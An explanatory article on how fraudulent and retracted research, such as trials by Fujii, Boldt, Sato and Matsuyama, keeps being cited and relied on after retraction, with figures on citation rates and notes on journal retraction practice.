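# How fraudulent research keeps shaping the literature after it is exposed

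## What a retraction does, and the main fraud cases

Fabrication is reporting data or results that nobody obtained. It is the most serious kind of research fraud, and its effects can spread beyond the original paper because scientists build on one another's publications. A journal that learns of the fabrication can retract the paper by publishing a notice that readers should no longer rely on it, but by then other people may have used the result for years. Contamination occurs when later work relies on a fabricated or otherwise invalid result, whether or not its authors know about the problem.

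In 2005 the Japanese physician Yoshihiro Sato and four colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* that folate and vitamin B12 had cut hip fractures by about four-fifths among older stroke patients. They described the study as a randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients get the treatment and which get a placebo. *JAMA* retracted the paper in 2016, citing scientific misconduct.

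Anyone working on fractures in those eleven years could have used the figure. The lightest use is a citation, perhaps to support a single sentence of background. A systematic review relies on it more heavily. Its reviewers search for all the research on a question by a stated method and summarise what they find, often with a meta-analysis, which statistically combines several studies' results into one estimate. An invented trial is included in the same way as a real one, and if its reported effect is large it can shift the estimate. Panels of specialists read such reviews when they write guidelines, which are recommendations to doctors about whom to treat and how. A doctor who followed such a guideline would probably never have seen the trial behind it. This is indirect reliance, the use of a false result taken from a later document without citing the original. A false result can also lead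 a doctoral student to spend years trying to explain an effect that does not exist, or a funder to pay for a larger trial to confirm it.

A result can also circulate before any journal accepts it. A preprint is a manuscript that its authors post publicly before peer review, in which other specialists check the paper for a journal. *Retracted randomized trials attributed to super-retractors and top-cited scientists with multiple retractions*, for instance, was a preprint before *JAMA Network Open* published the reviewed version in April 2026. The two versions remain separate documents, and a journal can retract only the version it published.

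### How journals mark a doubtful paper

Only the journal can retract a paper, and in practice its editor and publisher decide. Authors can ask for a retraction, and a university can send the journal its findings. Many journals base their rules on advisory guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body for editors and publishers.

COPE revised its retraction guidelines in 2025, and Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines and Issues Guidance* explains how an editor might choose between the available notices. A correction is for a small error that leaves the conclusions valid and involves no misconduct. A retraction is for clear evidence that the findings are unreliable or fabricated, and also for plagiarism, duplicate publication, unethical research and rigged peer review. An expression of concern warns readers that a paper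 is in doubt while the matter is unresolved. Editors use it when the worries are credible but the evidence is inconclusive, or when the author's institution is still investigating or has refused to.

An expression of concern is supposed to be an early warning. COPE recommends one if settling a credible concern will take several months, according to *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, an article on the news site Retraction Watch. The editor may later clear the paper, correct it or retract it. Some notices stay in place because nobody can settle the question.

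One ground for retraction in the 2025 guidance applies to systematic reviews and meta-analyses whose conclusions rely on content that a journal has since corrected or retracted. An editor who followed the guidance would therefore have to examine the reviews that pooled a fabricated trial as well as the trial itself.

A retracted paper normally stays online. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern* (2024), recommendations from the American standards body for libraries and publishing, treats the retraction notice as a separate publication and says readers should be able to see the paper's status wherever they find it. Removal, in which the publisher takes down the full text and keeps only the bibliographic record, is rare. NISO reserves it for cases such as a court order, a breach of privacy or a danger to public health. Practice varies a little. Under BMJ's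 *Correction and retraction policies*, a retraction note replaces the text of an article so far published only in its early online form.

Keeping the text readable lets other researchers examine what went wrong, but the warning then has to reach readers separately, through library catalogues and search services. The US National Library of Medicine, which runs the main index of medical papers, records a notice as a retraction if the journal labels it a retraction or a withdrawal, according to the Council of Science Editors' *Correcting the Literature*. NISO's working group found that some publishers gave the notice and the paper the same permanent identifier, and that some deleted the old record when they should have updated it. Even a notice that reaches the reader may explain little. "Sometimes a retraction notice will just say this paper has been retracted," COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir,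 told Retraction Watch. Only about 5% of citations to retracted papers acknowledge the retraction, according to Bakker (2025) in *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*.

### Fraud, error and the size of the record

A retraction is a judgement on a paper, and an editor needs to know only whether the findings hold. Whether anybody cheated is a separate question, usually for the author's employer, which has to establish intent and blame. *Corrections and Retractions*, a 2026 project of the National Academies, the main American scientific advisory body, concluded that journals and institutions should run these two inquiries separately but share information.

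An honest researcher who finds a programming mistake that reverses her result and asks the journal to retract her paper ends up on the same lists as someone who invented patients. Bradford's *Rising Retraction Rates* reports that misconduct accounted for 60% of retractions as of 8 April 2026. That count includes plagiarism and other ethical violations as well as invented data, so fabrication accounts for less than 60%. *Research integrity within systematic reviews* cites older studies that put the misconduct share at two-thirds, but suggests that the true share had risen. In health and basic life science, about a fifth of the retractions between 2016 and 2025 involved paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of manuscripts with fabricated or stolen data.

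Most large studies of retracted papers count retractions for every reason, so their figures don't measure fraud alone. This applies to much of the evidence on citations and on reviews. Some researchers do exclude certain retractions. EASE's *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (2025) describes a study that dropped republished papers and cases unrelated to author error, leaving 39,468 retractions that could be matched to citation data. Even that set includes both honest mistakes by authors and deceit.

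Most of this research starts from the Retraction Watch database. Crossref, the registry that issues papers' permanent identifiers, acquired it in September 2023, when it held about 43,000 retractions. By spring 2026 it held more than 64,000 articles, though Bradford notes that some are expressions of concern, corrections or papers that journals later reinstated. RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report* describes an open database of more than 130,000 publications retracted or withdrawn since 2000, assembled from the Retraction Watch data and several other sources. Whether the Retraction Watch database is the largest public list, as it is often called, therefore depends on what one counts.

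The number of retractions grows unevenly. Journals retracted more than 10,000 articles in 2023, a record according to TUHH (2026), the technical university in Hamburg. A large part of the surge came from one publisher, Hindawi, which was removing papers produced by paper mills. In 2025 the worldwide figure was a little over 5,000. The share of retracted articles has stayed below 0.22% in every year, according to the account of the National Academies report in UA.News' *National Academies call for faster corrections or retractions of scientific papers*. Retraction rates differ far more between publishers than between years. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, found 3.97 retractions per 10,000 publications at Elsevier and 320.02 at Hindawi. A publisher will retract more papers if it looks for bad ones, or if it has let in a great many and is then forced to act, so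 these rates are not a reliable measure of how dishonest its authors are.

For the same reason, a low retraction count is weak evidence of a clean literature. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* (Lyu, Matbouriahi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one team applied a checklist for untrustworthy trials to 95 randomised trials in systematic reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for strict methods. The team had some concerns about 24 of the trials and serious concerns about another 6. Journals had retracted, or attached an expression of concern to, only 2 of those 30. A flag on a checklist does not prove fabrication, but if the 6 serious cases deserved a notice, at least 4 had not received one.

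### The researchers whose cases recur

Most of what is known about contamination comes from tracing the work of a handful of researchers in unusual detail. Three of them were anaesthesiologists. Scott Reuben, at Baystate Medical Center in Massachusetts, studied pain relief after surgery. His papers date mostly from the late 1990s and the 2000s, and journals began retracting them in 2009. Joachim Boldt, in Ludwigshafen, Germany, studied the fluids that doctors give to patients who lose blood in surgery or intensive care. His hospital dismissed him in 2010, after a career of several decades. From the early 1990s, Yoshitaka Fujii, in Japan, published trials of drugs for nausea and vomiting after surgery. Toho University dismissed him in 2012.

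Don Poldermans, of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, studied whether beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart, protect patients during operations other than heart surgery. Erasmus dismissed him in November 2011 for breaches of research integrity. He said the breaches were unintentional. Sato, whose 2005 trial appears above, claimed to have run trials of treatments against bone loss and hip fracture, many of them in patients with stroke, Parkinson's disease or dementia. Most of these trials date from the late 1990s and the 2000s, and the retractions began in the mid-2010s.

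Two of the main fraud cases were outside medicine. Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist at Tilburg University in the Netherlands until 2011, made up data for papers on how people judge themselves and others. Retraction Watch had counted 54 retractions by the time he gave a TEDx talk about the affair. Jan Hendrik Schön, a German physicist at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, reported a series of spectacular results on molecular transistors and superconductivity around 2000. Bell Labs dismissed him in September 2002, after a committee of outside scientists found misconduct.

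Boldt, Fujii and Sato also account for many of the retracted trials. Lyu and colleagues checked the authors' names on 1,330 randomised trials from the Retraction Watch database, as of November 2024, against the 30 researchers with the most retractions in any field. Six of the 30, whom they call superretractors, had co-authored 290 of the trials, or 22%.

| Researcher | Field | Country | Retracted trials | All retracted articles |
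|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshitaka Fujii | Anaesthesiology | Japan | 121 | 172 |
| Joachim Boldt | Anaesthesiology | Germany | 119 | 221 |
| Yuhji Saitoh | Anaesthesiology | Japan | 44 | 56 |
| Yoshihiro Sato | Endocrinology and metabolism | Japan | 30 | 124 |
| Jun Iwamoto | Endocrinology and metabolism | Japan | 24 | 91 |
| Hironobu Ueshima | Anaesthesiology | Japan | 4 | 124 |

The trial counts in the table add up to more than 290 because 52 trials had more than one of the six as authors. Iwamoto, for example, often published with Sato, but Boldt and Fujii worked independently and on different topics. Together, Boldt and Fujii account for 240 trials, about 18% of the whole set.

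Once an author has several retractions, investigators go through everything else he published, and few other researchers face that scrutiny. A 2019 analysis found that journals had retracted all but 9% of the papers by Reuben, Boldt and Fujii that were eligible for retraction. Lyu and colleagues think this scrutiny has probably inflated the six authors' share of retracted trials substantially, so the six did not necessarily commit a fifth of the fraud in clinical trials. They also warn against using retraction as a stand-in for fraud, since their set includes trials retracted for any reason. In 2011, for example, a group of editors retracted more than 80 of Boldt's papers because he could not show ethical approval for the studies, which does not establish that he invented data.

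Half of the six authors' retracted trials appeared in 2000 or earlier, while the median publication year of the remaining 1,040 is 2020. If journals keep retracting many recent trials by other people, the six authors' 22% share will shrink even if researchers are no more honest than before.

The longer a trial stands before retraction, the more it tends to contaminate later research. The six superretractors' trials stood for a median of about 14 years, compared with about 16 months for the others, and collected a median of 21 citations, compared with 5. When Lyu and colleagues included both factors in one statistical model, time before retraction predicted a trial's citations, but having a superretractor as an author had no statistically significant effect of its own.

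## Why retracted papers keep being cited

A post-retraction citation appears after a journal has retracted the cited paper. If the citing author mentions the retraction, the citation is called acknowledged. An author can reasonably cite a retracted trial as a warning, but a reader who sees the trial cited without that warning will probably take it for sound evidence.

Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, were the first to count, across a whole database, how many citations of retracted papers acknowledged the retraction. They took the 7,813 papers that PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's search service, listed as retracted in August 2020. They searched about two million open-access articles for sentences or table entries citing any of these papers, and found 48,134 such citations. Of these, 13,252 came from articles published after the calendar year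 of the retraction, and only 722 of those (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

To find the 722, they searched by computer for word fragments such as "retract" and "withdr" in the citing sentence and the five sentences on either side. They also looked for articles that cited the retraction notice alongside the paper. They checked the results by hand, since "withdrawal" in a biomedical article may refer to a patient's symptoms. If an article acknowledged the retraction once, they counted every sentence in it that cited the paper as acknowledging it, so the 5.4% slightly overstates how often retractions are acknowledged. Counting each citing article once per retracted paper gives 4.5%. However, the search could have missed articles whose only warning was the word "retracted" in the reference list. In the one case where researchers checked this by hand, Andrew Wakefield's paper on vaccines and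 autism, about a fifth of the acknowledgements were only in the reference list. The same proportion here would raise the 5.4% to a little under 7%.

Hsiao and Schneider also looked at where in an article the citations appeared. Before retraction, 24% of the citing sentences were in introductions, 28% in discussions and 7% in methods sections. Afterwards the shares were 30%, 31% and 5%. They concluded that retraction did not change how authors cited the papers. This evidence is indirect, because a sentence's position is only a rough guide to its purpose. The small shift towards introductions and discussions may mean that slightly fewer authors were using the retracted methods or data, but the change would probably have been much bigger if most citing authors had known about the retractions.

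The share of citations that acknowledged the retraction was about as low a generation earlier. In the late 1990s John Budd, of the University of Missouri, and his colleagues found 235 retracted papers in MEDLINE, the medical index at the core of PubMed, and 2,034 citations to them made after retraction. The table combines Hsiao and Schneider's result with earlier ones, most of which they collected. The figures are much higher in studies of famous cases than in studies of retracted papers in general.

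| Retracted papers | Later citations examined | Share acknowledging the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| 235 papers in MEDLINE (1990s study) | 1,893 | 7.5% |
| 265 papers in MEDLINE, retracted 2001–2005 | 4,917 | 4.1% |
| Papers in PubMed (Hsiao and Schneider) | 13,252 | 5.4% |
| 81 dentistry papers | 685 | 5.4% |
| 46 psychology papers | 131 | 16.0% |
| 20 papers by Diederik Stapel | 102 | 12.7% |
| 25 papers by Scott Reuben | 267 | 25.8% |
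| One Covid-19 paper | 214 | 37.9% |
| Two Covid-19 papers | 200 | 47.5% |
| Wakefield's paper, cited 2005–2010 | 322 | 38.2% |
| Wakefield's paper, cited 2011–2018 | 502 | 71.7% |

### Why notorious papers differ

Reuben, the anaesthesiologist who fabricated data on pain relief, received a six-month prison sentence, but about three-quarters of the later citations to his retracted papers did not mention the retraction. According to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, a more recent Austrian study found 420 citations to his work between 2009 and 2019. Of these, 360 were to retracted papers, and most did not note the retraction.

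Stapel's fraud was at least as well known among psychologists. *Retracted papers die hard*, a study by Luis Morís Fernández and Miguel Vadillo of the Autonomous University of Madrid, examined 20 of his widely cited papers and found 102 citations published at least a year after retraction, according to Kloptdatwel's *Stapel nog steeds geciteerd* (2019), an article on a Dutch sceptics' website. Of these citations, 80 had no caveat, 9 referred only to something neutral such as his methods, and 13 mentioned the retraction. Scientists were still citing him regularly in late 2022, according to *Fraudulent research Diederik Stapel still often cited* (2022), from Tilburg University's news site, Univers.

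These numbers are small, however. The 102 citations come to about five per paper over six or seven years. Citations had begun to fall before the journals retracted any of the papers, probably because of the press coverage. The scandal seems to have discouraged many psychologists from citing Stapel, but done little to make those who kept citing him mention the fraud.

Wakefield's 1998 paper in *The Lancet* claimed a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Ten of its authors retracted that interpretation in 2004, and the journal retracted the whole paper in 2010. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* (Suelzer, Deal and colleagues, 2019) covers 1,153 works that cited the paper. Of those published from 2005 to 2010, 38.2% mentioned the partial retraction. Of those published from 2011 to 2018, 71.7% mentioned either the partial or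 the full retraction, rising to 88.5% in 2018 alone.

People cite this paper for different reasons from most retracted work. Nearly three-quarters of its citations were negative, and most had been negative from the start, when other researchers criticised its small sample. Authors also cite it as part of the history of the antivaccine movement, which includes the retraction. By contrast, an author who cites one of Reuben's trials probably wants evidence about a painkiller and may not know who Reuben was. Reuben and Stapel also have dozens of retracted papers, so even a reader who remembers either scandal may not recognise a particular title.

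Leaving out the retraction may also do less harm in Wakefield's case. From 2011 to 2018, 142 works cited his paper without mentioning either retraction, but many of them may still have rejected its finding.

Retracted Covid-19 papers were also widely publicized, and a correspondingly high share of their citations acknowledged the retraction. In a study of 214 citations to one such paper, 38% were negative, 30% positive and the rest neutral. In a broader sample covering 33 retracted Covid-19 papers, only 4 of 19 citations acknowledged the retraction, though 19 is too few for a reliable percentage. Publicity can also attract citations. *Retracted papers never die in the age of COVID-19* (2023), a post on the medical blog Respectful Insolence, describes a study in which retracted Covid-19 papers had far more citations than average and kept collecting many after retraction. A famous paper can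 therefore mislead more readers than an obscure one, even if a high share of its citations acknowledge the retraction. Half of the retracted papers in Hsiao and Schneider's data had no more than two citations after retraction.

Publicity could also raise the share of citations that acknowledge the retraction by deterring people who would otherwise have cited the paper without knowing about it. More of the remaining citations would then come from people writing about the fraud. Hsiao and Schneider cite a study of 387 retracted trials that fits this explanation. It found that citations fell further when the retraction was one of a large batch that received wide media attention.

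### Whether retraction lowers citation

The share of citations that acknowledge a retraction can't show whether retraction deters authors, because it leaves out everyone who decided not to cite the paper. One test is to compare a paper's citations before and after retraction, but the totals can mislead when the two periods differ in length. A 2005 paper in *Science* by Fukuhara and colleagues, which the journal retracted in 2007, had 232 citations before retraction and 1,192 afterwards, according to Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl (2022), in *Self-correction in science*. The first figure covers about two years and the second about fifteen, so the yearly rate fell from roughly 116 to 80.

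Even yearly citation rates can mislead when compared before and after a retraction, because citations to an ordinary paper usually rise for the first few years and decline after five to ten. If a journal retracts a paper whose citations are already declining, the retraction will appear to have caused losses that age would have caused anyway. If the journal retracts the paper within months of publication, the paper may collect more citations afterwards because it had hardly any time to collect them before.

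*Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, a 2024 review of a field that looks for signs of disease in small RNA molecules, found that 238 of the 792 retracted papers with any citations, about 30%, had more after retraction than before. It also found that post-retraction citations accumulated over time, and suggested that retraction had not reduced citation. But a running total can never fall, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how many citations these papers would have had if they had not been retracted.

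Kühberger and colleagues compared citations of retracted and unretracted papers. They started with 4,159 retracted papers from PubMed and, where they could, matched each with a randomly chosen unretracted paper from the same journal and year, which gave them 3,240 controls. They then counted each retracted paper's yearly citations for up to five years before and five years after its retraction, and counted its control's citations using the same dates.

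| Average citations per year | Retracted, before | Retracted, after | Controls, before | Controls, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 4.85 | 1.93 | 3.88 | 4.73 |
| Retracted within two years of publication | 0.62 | 1.53 | 0.57 | 5.09 |
| Retracted later | 5.46 | 2.15 | 4.40 | 4.50 |

Comparing a paper's citations before and after retraction can be misleading. For papers retracted within two years, citations more than doubled after retraction, from 0.62 to 1.53 a year, but citations of the controls rose from almost the same starting point to 5.09. The retracted papers ended up with 70% fewer citations a year than the controls.

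Kühberger and colleagues put the loss of citations at about 60% for the whole sample. The estimate is higher if we assume that citations to the retracted papers would otherwise have grown at the same rate as citations to the controls, which rose by a factor of 4.73/3.88, or about 1.22. At that rate, the retracted papers would have gone from 4.85 citations a year to about 5.9. They actually received 1.93, a loss of about 67%.

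*Governing knowledge in the scientific community* (Furman, Jensen and Murray, 2012) studied papers retracted from the biomedical literature between 1972 and 2006. It compared 677 retracted papers with the articles published just before and after each one, as explained by The Scholarly Kitchen (2012), a blog on academic publishing. Yearly citations of the retracted papers fell by 65% relative to these controls, with the loss growing from 50% in the first year to 72% by the tenth.

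Neale and colleagues studied a similar set of papers to Furman's team but found no significant difference between retracted papers and controls. When a blog reader asked why, Furman replied that Neale's team had compared total citations after retraction, whereas his own had compared each paper's citation rate with its earlier rate. Papers that are later retracted tend to start with more citations than controls, so their citations can fall steeply and end up level with those of the controls. Comparing only the later totals would miss that fall.

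Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, matched papers more closely. They compared retracted papers with controls from the same field and year that had nearly the same citation history before the retraction. They chose the controls from the 26 million articles in the Web of Science, a citation database covering all disciplines. Five or more years after retraction, yearly citations were 86% below those of the controls when the authors had reported the error themselves, and 82% below when they had not. These figures are higher than the others partly because they leave out the first years after retraction, when the loss is smaller.

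Retraction therefore usually cuts a paper's citations by more than half. However, Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes one recent comparison, of trials by a single nutrition researcher, that found little evidence of any effect. The controlled estimates are averages, and they include the effects of everything that happens around a retraction, such as rumours and newspaper reports. Stapel's citations fell before the notices appeared, so the notices can't have caused all of the decline.

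Other papers lose citations as well. Lu and colleagues found that when authors had not reported the error themselves, their earlier, unretracted papers lost an average of 6.9% of their yearly citations. The average author had about 26 such papers, which together lost almost as many citations as the retracted paper. When authors had reported the error, their earlier work had no significant loss. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014), in *Retractions*, found a lasting fall of 5% to 10% in citations to related articles, with a bigger fall after misconduct than after honest mistakes. Many scientists therefore do react to retractions, and some become wary of work that may be sound.

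### How a retracted paper gets into a reference list

Some authors finish their articles before a paper they cite is retracted. Hsiao and Schneider cite average delays between submission and publication of 120 and 139 days at two groups of biomedical journals, and a median of 224 days at medical journals, where the slowest paper took 1,034. To allow for these delays, some researchers start counting post-retraction citations a month after the notice and others after six months, while Hsiao and Schneider wait until the next calendar year. Their rule excludes many citations written before the retraction, but it allows only a few weeks for a paper retracted in December. Publication delays can explain a burst of citations in the first year or so, but not why authors were still citing Stapel approvingly in 2018.

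Retracted papers also keep being cited because researchers rely on saved copies. A researcher who downloaded a paper in 2008 has little reason to revisit the journal's website before citing it in 2012. Phil Davis, who wrote the Scholarly Kitchen article, had searched for copies of retracted papers outside publishers' websites and found many on the pages of university staff and laboratories, in library repositories and on commercial sites promoting supplements or surgery. Others were in personal libraries in Mendeley, a program for organising references. Some publishers now put a logo in the PDF that readers can click to check the paper's status, but readers have to think to click it. Zotero, another reference program, warns users if a journal retracts a paper already in their library.

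Even the official copy of a retracted paper sometimes lacks a warning. In one study that Hsiao and Schneider cite, 22% of 233 retracted papers had no watermark or clear label, as did 12% of 123 in a later sample. When another team looked up 150 retracted papers in several databases, PubMed labelled all of them as retracted, while CINAHL, a database for nursing and related professions, labelled none. When Kühberger and colleagues looked up the Fukuhara paper in October 2022, fifteen years after its retraction, its page on the *Science* website still had no retraction label, although the PDF did.

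A retraction label can also disappear when an author imports a paper's details into reference software. Suelzer and colleagues found that the Web of Science and *The Lancet* add the word "retracted" to the title, so the imported reference includes the warning. PubMed displays a banner but leaves the title alone, so the imported reference shows the retraction only in the "publication type" field, which many users would overlook. *JAMA* watermarked its retracted papers, but the imported reference did not show the retraction.

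Better labels would help but probably wouldn't solve the whole problem. PubMed had marked every paper in Hsiao and Schneider's sample as retracted by 2020. Some of those labels may have been late, but many authors could have found the warning with a quick search. Evidently most authors either didn't search or didn't mention what they found.

One explanation is that researchers cite retracted papers without opening them. In Quartz's *Researchers keep citing these retracted papers*, Budd said that some authors may copy references from other articles that cite the retracted work, in which case they wouldn't see the retraction notice. Woo and Walsh tested a similar idea in *On the shoulders of fallen giants* (2024), using 2,123 retracted papers and about 95,000 articles that cited them. They used software to measure how much each citing article differed in subject from the retracted paper. Citations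 from distant fields were more likely to come after the retraction, and this pattern was much stronger when the retracted paper had appeared in a prestigious journal.

Woo and Walsh think that authors writing outside their specialty choose references by surface features, such as a relevant title in a respected journal, perhaps without reading the paper. Their data fit this well, but they didn't observe anyone choosing a reference, and specialists might simply hear about retractions sooner. Either way, someone who takes a reference from another bibliography won't see a watermark on the original, so Woo and Walsh think changing institutional rules may work better than making labels more prominent.

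Peer reviewers and editors could catch these citations before publication. In *The Undead Findings are Among Us*, the psychologist Zwaan (2014) describes reviewing a manuscript that cited several of Stapel's retracted papers and pointing this out in his report. Zwaan knew the case, but a reviewer from another field might not have. Suelzer and colleagues think editors and reviewers probably rely on authors to get their references right.

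Finally, some authors cite a retracted paper knowing its status. Hsiao and Schneider read all 722 of the acknowledged citations and sorted them by purpose. About 63% described the retracted paper as related work, often as an early step in the history of a topic. Another 9% used it as an example of bad science, and 6% concerned an attempt to reproduce the finding. In systematic reviews, the most common reason was to explain why the reviewers had excluded the paper. These percentages are approximate, because a second person sorted a sample of 100 and agreed only moderately with the first.

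However, an author may know about a retraction and not mention it, because the citation is convenient or the problem seems irrelevant to the point at hand. *Post retraction citations in context* (Bar-Ilan and Halevi, 2017) describes a paper on dividing brain scans into regions that was too similar to an earlier paper by other people. Its authors asked for the retraction in 2014, and its citations rose afterwards. The method may have worked well, although none of the citing authors credited the earlier paper. Woo and Walsh argue that authors should include a caveat even when they have a legitimate reason to cite a retracted paper. Nobody has measured how often authors leave out a retraction on purpose.

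### Passing mentions and reliance on the result

The effect of a citation on later research depends on what the author uses it for. A retracted trial may be one of twenty references behind a statement that many groups have studied a drug, and the author could delete it without changing anything else in the article. But a researcher who used the trial's result to choose a dose or support the main conclusion may have to redo the work.

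Budd and two colleagues tried to separate these uses in a 2011 study, which Davis quotes in the comments on the Scholarly Kitchen article. They examined 247 citations to papers retracted in 2000. In 193 (78%), the citing author mentioned the paper as background, as if it were valid. In another 40 (16%), the author made substantive use of it, usually in the methods, findings or discussion, and some of these authors described it as a basis for their own work. In the remaining 14, the author acknowledged the retraction.

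Hsiao and Schneider's much larger sample also suggests that most citations are passing mentions. After retraction, 79% of citing articles mentioned the retracted paper only once, compared with 70% before. This is weaker evidence than Budd's, because an article that mentions a trial only once may still rely on it, for example by taking a dose from it.

Studies of tone are less useful for showing whether a paper relies on retracted work. In *The continued citation of retracted publications in dentistry*, Theis-Mahon and Bakker (2020) classed 69% of 685 post-retraction citations as positive, rather than negative or neutral. But an author can cite a paper approvingly in a list of background references without relying on it. Automatic sorting adds further problems. Kühberger and colleagues report that the citation website Scite classed only 8 citations to Wakefield's paper as contrasting with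 it. Suelzer's team, however, read the citing works and judged 838 of them negative.

Even a passing mention of a retracted paper adds to its citation count, which makes it look more authoritative, and gives other authors another chance to copy the reference. Furman noted in his reply on the Scholarly Kitchen that the effect of such mentions is hard to judge. His team had found that some authors cited retracted work on human embryonic stem cells only to show that the subject was important, while others repeated the result withdrawn in the retraction notice.

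Counts of post-retraction citations leave out everyone who cited the paper before it was retracted. The size of this group depends largely on how long the journal takes to act. In Woo and Walsh's sample, between 38% and 44% of all citations came after retraction. For papers by the bone researchers Yoshihiro Sato and Jun Iwamoto, whose trials went unretracted for many years, another study found that only 237 of 3,925 citations, or 6%, came after a retraction notice or an expression of concern, while the other 3,688 were made before there was any notice to acknowledge.

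## How a false result spreads past the papers that cite it

A citation count includes only the papers that list the retracted paper in their references. Suppose someone publishes an invented trial of a drug, and a second author describes its result in a review of treatments for the disease. A third author then writes that the drug works and cites the review. Her article relies on the invented trial without citing it. If the journal retracts the trial, anyone who looks up the articles citing it will find the review but miss hers, and a fourth author may already have repeated her claim.

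Retraction warnings get lost in the same way. Reference software that checks a user's library for retractions would find nothing wrong with the third author's list, because it cites the review rather than the original paper, and nobody has retracted the review. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* deals with the opposite habit, in which authors learn of a paper through a later one but cite only the original. This makes a false result easier to trace, because a citation search for the original will find their work, even though they may never have read the original.

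If a review cites a fraudulent paper and a third paper cites the review, that doesn't prove the third paper relies on the false result, since it might cite the review for something else. To establish indirect reliance, somebody has to read each article and work out where its claim came from. This is slow, and the best evidence comes from a few individual cases.

### The Matsuyama trial

In December 2005 the journal *Chest* published a trial by Wataru Matsuyama and colleagues on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that makes breathing difficult. For two years, 64 patients supposedly took supplements of either omega-3 or omega-6 fatty acids. The omega-3 group reportedly did better on a six-minute walking test and had less inflammation. *Chest* retracted the paper in October 2008, after the authors' university found that Matsuyama had falsified data.

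Jodi Schneider, of the University of Illinois, and three colleagues followed the trial's citations to the end of 2019. They found 148 works that cited it directly, 116 of them published more than two months after the retraction. Of the 112 they could examine, only 5 (4.5%) mentioned the retraction, close to the rate that Hsiao and Schneider found for retracted papers in general. Members of Schneider's team had written three of the five. The other two were a survey of retracted drug research and a Cochrane review. Retraction Watch's *More evidence scientists continue to cite retracted papers* describes an earlier count, which found 52 citations after the retraction, two of them mentioning it.

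Part of the explanation is that none of the full-text copies the team checked in 2020 showed that the paper had been retracted. The trial's citations in the Web of Science rose from 7 in the two years before the retraction to 14 in the two years after. That increase may be partly because the paper was less than three years old when *Chest* retracted it.

Of the 107 works that cited the trial without mentioning its retraction, 44 described the trial's methods or results, so they could pass these on to readers. Others cited it only for a general point. The 107 works included teaching materials from 2017 for a European course in clinical nutrition.

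Schneider's team then found 2,542 articles that cited the 148 papers citing the trial directly. They treated this number as the worst case, because most of those articles could have had nothing to do with COPD or omega-3. To find actual reliance on the trial, they took the 35 most recent works that described its methods or results without mentioning the retraction. These works had drawn 161 citations, and the team could read 152 of the citing articles. They judged that 23 of those articles (15%) had probably or possibly taken a claim that came at least partly from Matsuyama.

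All 23 had taken the claim from one of four reviews, 18 of them from a 2012 article by Giudetti and Cagnazzo on omega-3 and airway diseases. Giudetti and Cagnazzo described Matsuyama's results in detail, four years after the retraction, and concluded that the supplements were particularly beneficial in COPD. Their only evidence for an effect on inflammation in COPD was the retracted trial. Researchers studying how lungs recover from dust then cited the review to explain why omega-3 was worth testing. The claim also reached an Irish nutrition shop through a different review, and the shop told athletes that COPD patients sometimes receive these fats and that they might speed recovery from illness.

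Schneider's team could trace the claim because no other trial had studied the same question. If there had been ten trials of omega-3 in COPD, a claim that it helps could have come from any of them. Indirect reliance is therefore hardest to detect when genuine results support the same claim as the false one, although readers who have that genuine evidence are also less badly misled. The 23 cases are judgements about where an idea came from, and some authors may have had other grounds for what they wrote.

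### A case where the result stopped

Van der Vet and Nijveen (2016), in *Propagation of errors in citation networks*, looked for the spread of a retracted result past the papers that cited it and found none. They studied a 2012 *Nature* paper in which Narayan and colleagues reported that blocking a protein called SIRT2 prevents a form of cell death. *Nature* retracted the paper in February 2014, after several groups failed to reproduce the finding. Nobody had established fraud, and two later papers suggested that the finding might be right.

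Van der Vet and Nijveen traced every chain of citations leading back to the retracted Narayan paper. The network contained 187 articles in March 2014 and 1,626 a year later, of which 57 cited Narayan directly. Only two of those 57 showed any awareness of the retraction. About half of the 57 were reviews, and all but one of these reviews summarised the paper's main finding as fact.

To see whether the finding had spread further, they searched for articles about both this family of proteins and this kind of cell death. They read the ten that were in the network but did not cite Narayan. One had a sentence that resembled Narayan's result, but it cited a source outside the network, so they found no case of further spread.

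They attributed this to the paper's prominence. It had appeared in *Nature* with a commentary, so anybody writing about SIRT2 and cell death would know it and cite it directly. They speculated that a result from an obscure journal would spread more slowly, but that people would lose track of its source more easily.

The two studies are compatible, partly because they covered different periods. Van der Vet and Nijveen stopped 13 months after the retraction, when 64% of the articles in their network had no citations yet. Schneider's team covered 11 years, long enough for Giudetti and Cagnazzo to write their review and for others to draw on it.

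They also searched for different kinds of article. Van der Vet and Nijveen's keywords found articles by specialists, who are most likely to know the original. Their search would probably have missed a study of dust in the lungs, even if its introduction had used the result. In the Matsuyama case, much of the reliance came from researchers who worked on another subject and needed a sentence of background.

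Finally, ten articles is a small sample. If each had the same 15% chance of relying on the result as the articles in Schneider's study, a sample of ten would contain no cases about one time in five. Van der Vet and Nijveen's finding reasonably supports the view that specialists cite a famous paper directly, but it is only weak evidence that indirect reliance is rare.

### A simple model of the total

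A branching model, like those used for epidemics, gives a rough idea of how many papers could be involved. Let R be the average number of further papers that rely on the result because of each paper that already relies on it. One relying paper leads on average to R others, these lead to R², those to R³, and so on. The expected total, including the first paper, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R), if R is below 1.

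If R is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. In reality, the growth would stop when there were no more authors interested in the subject.

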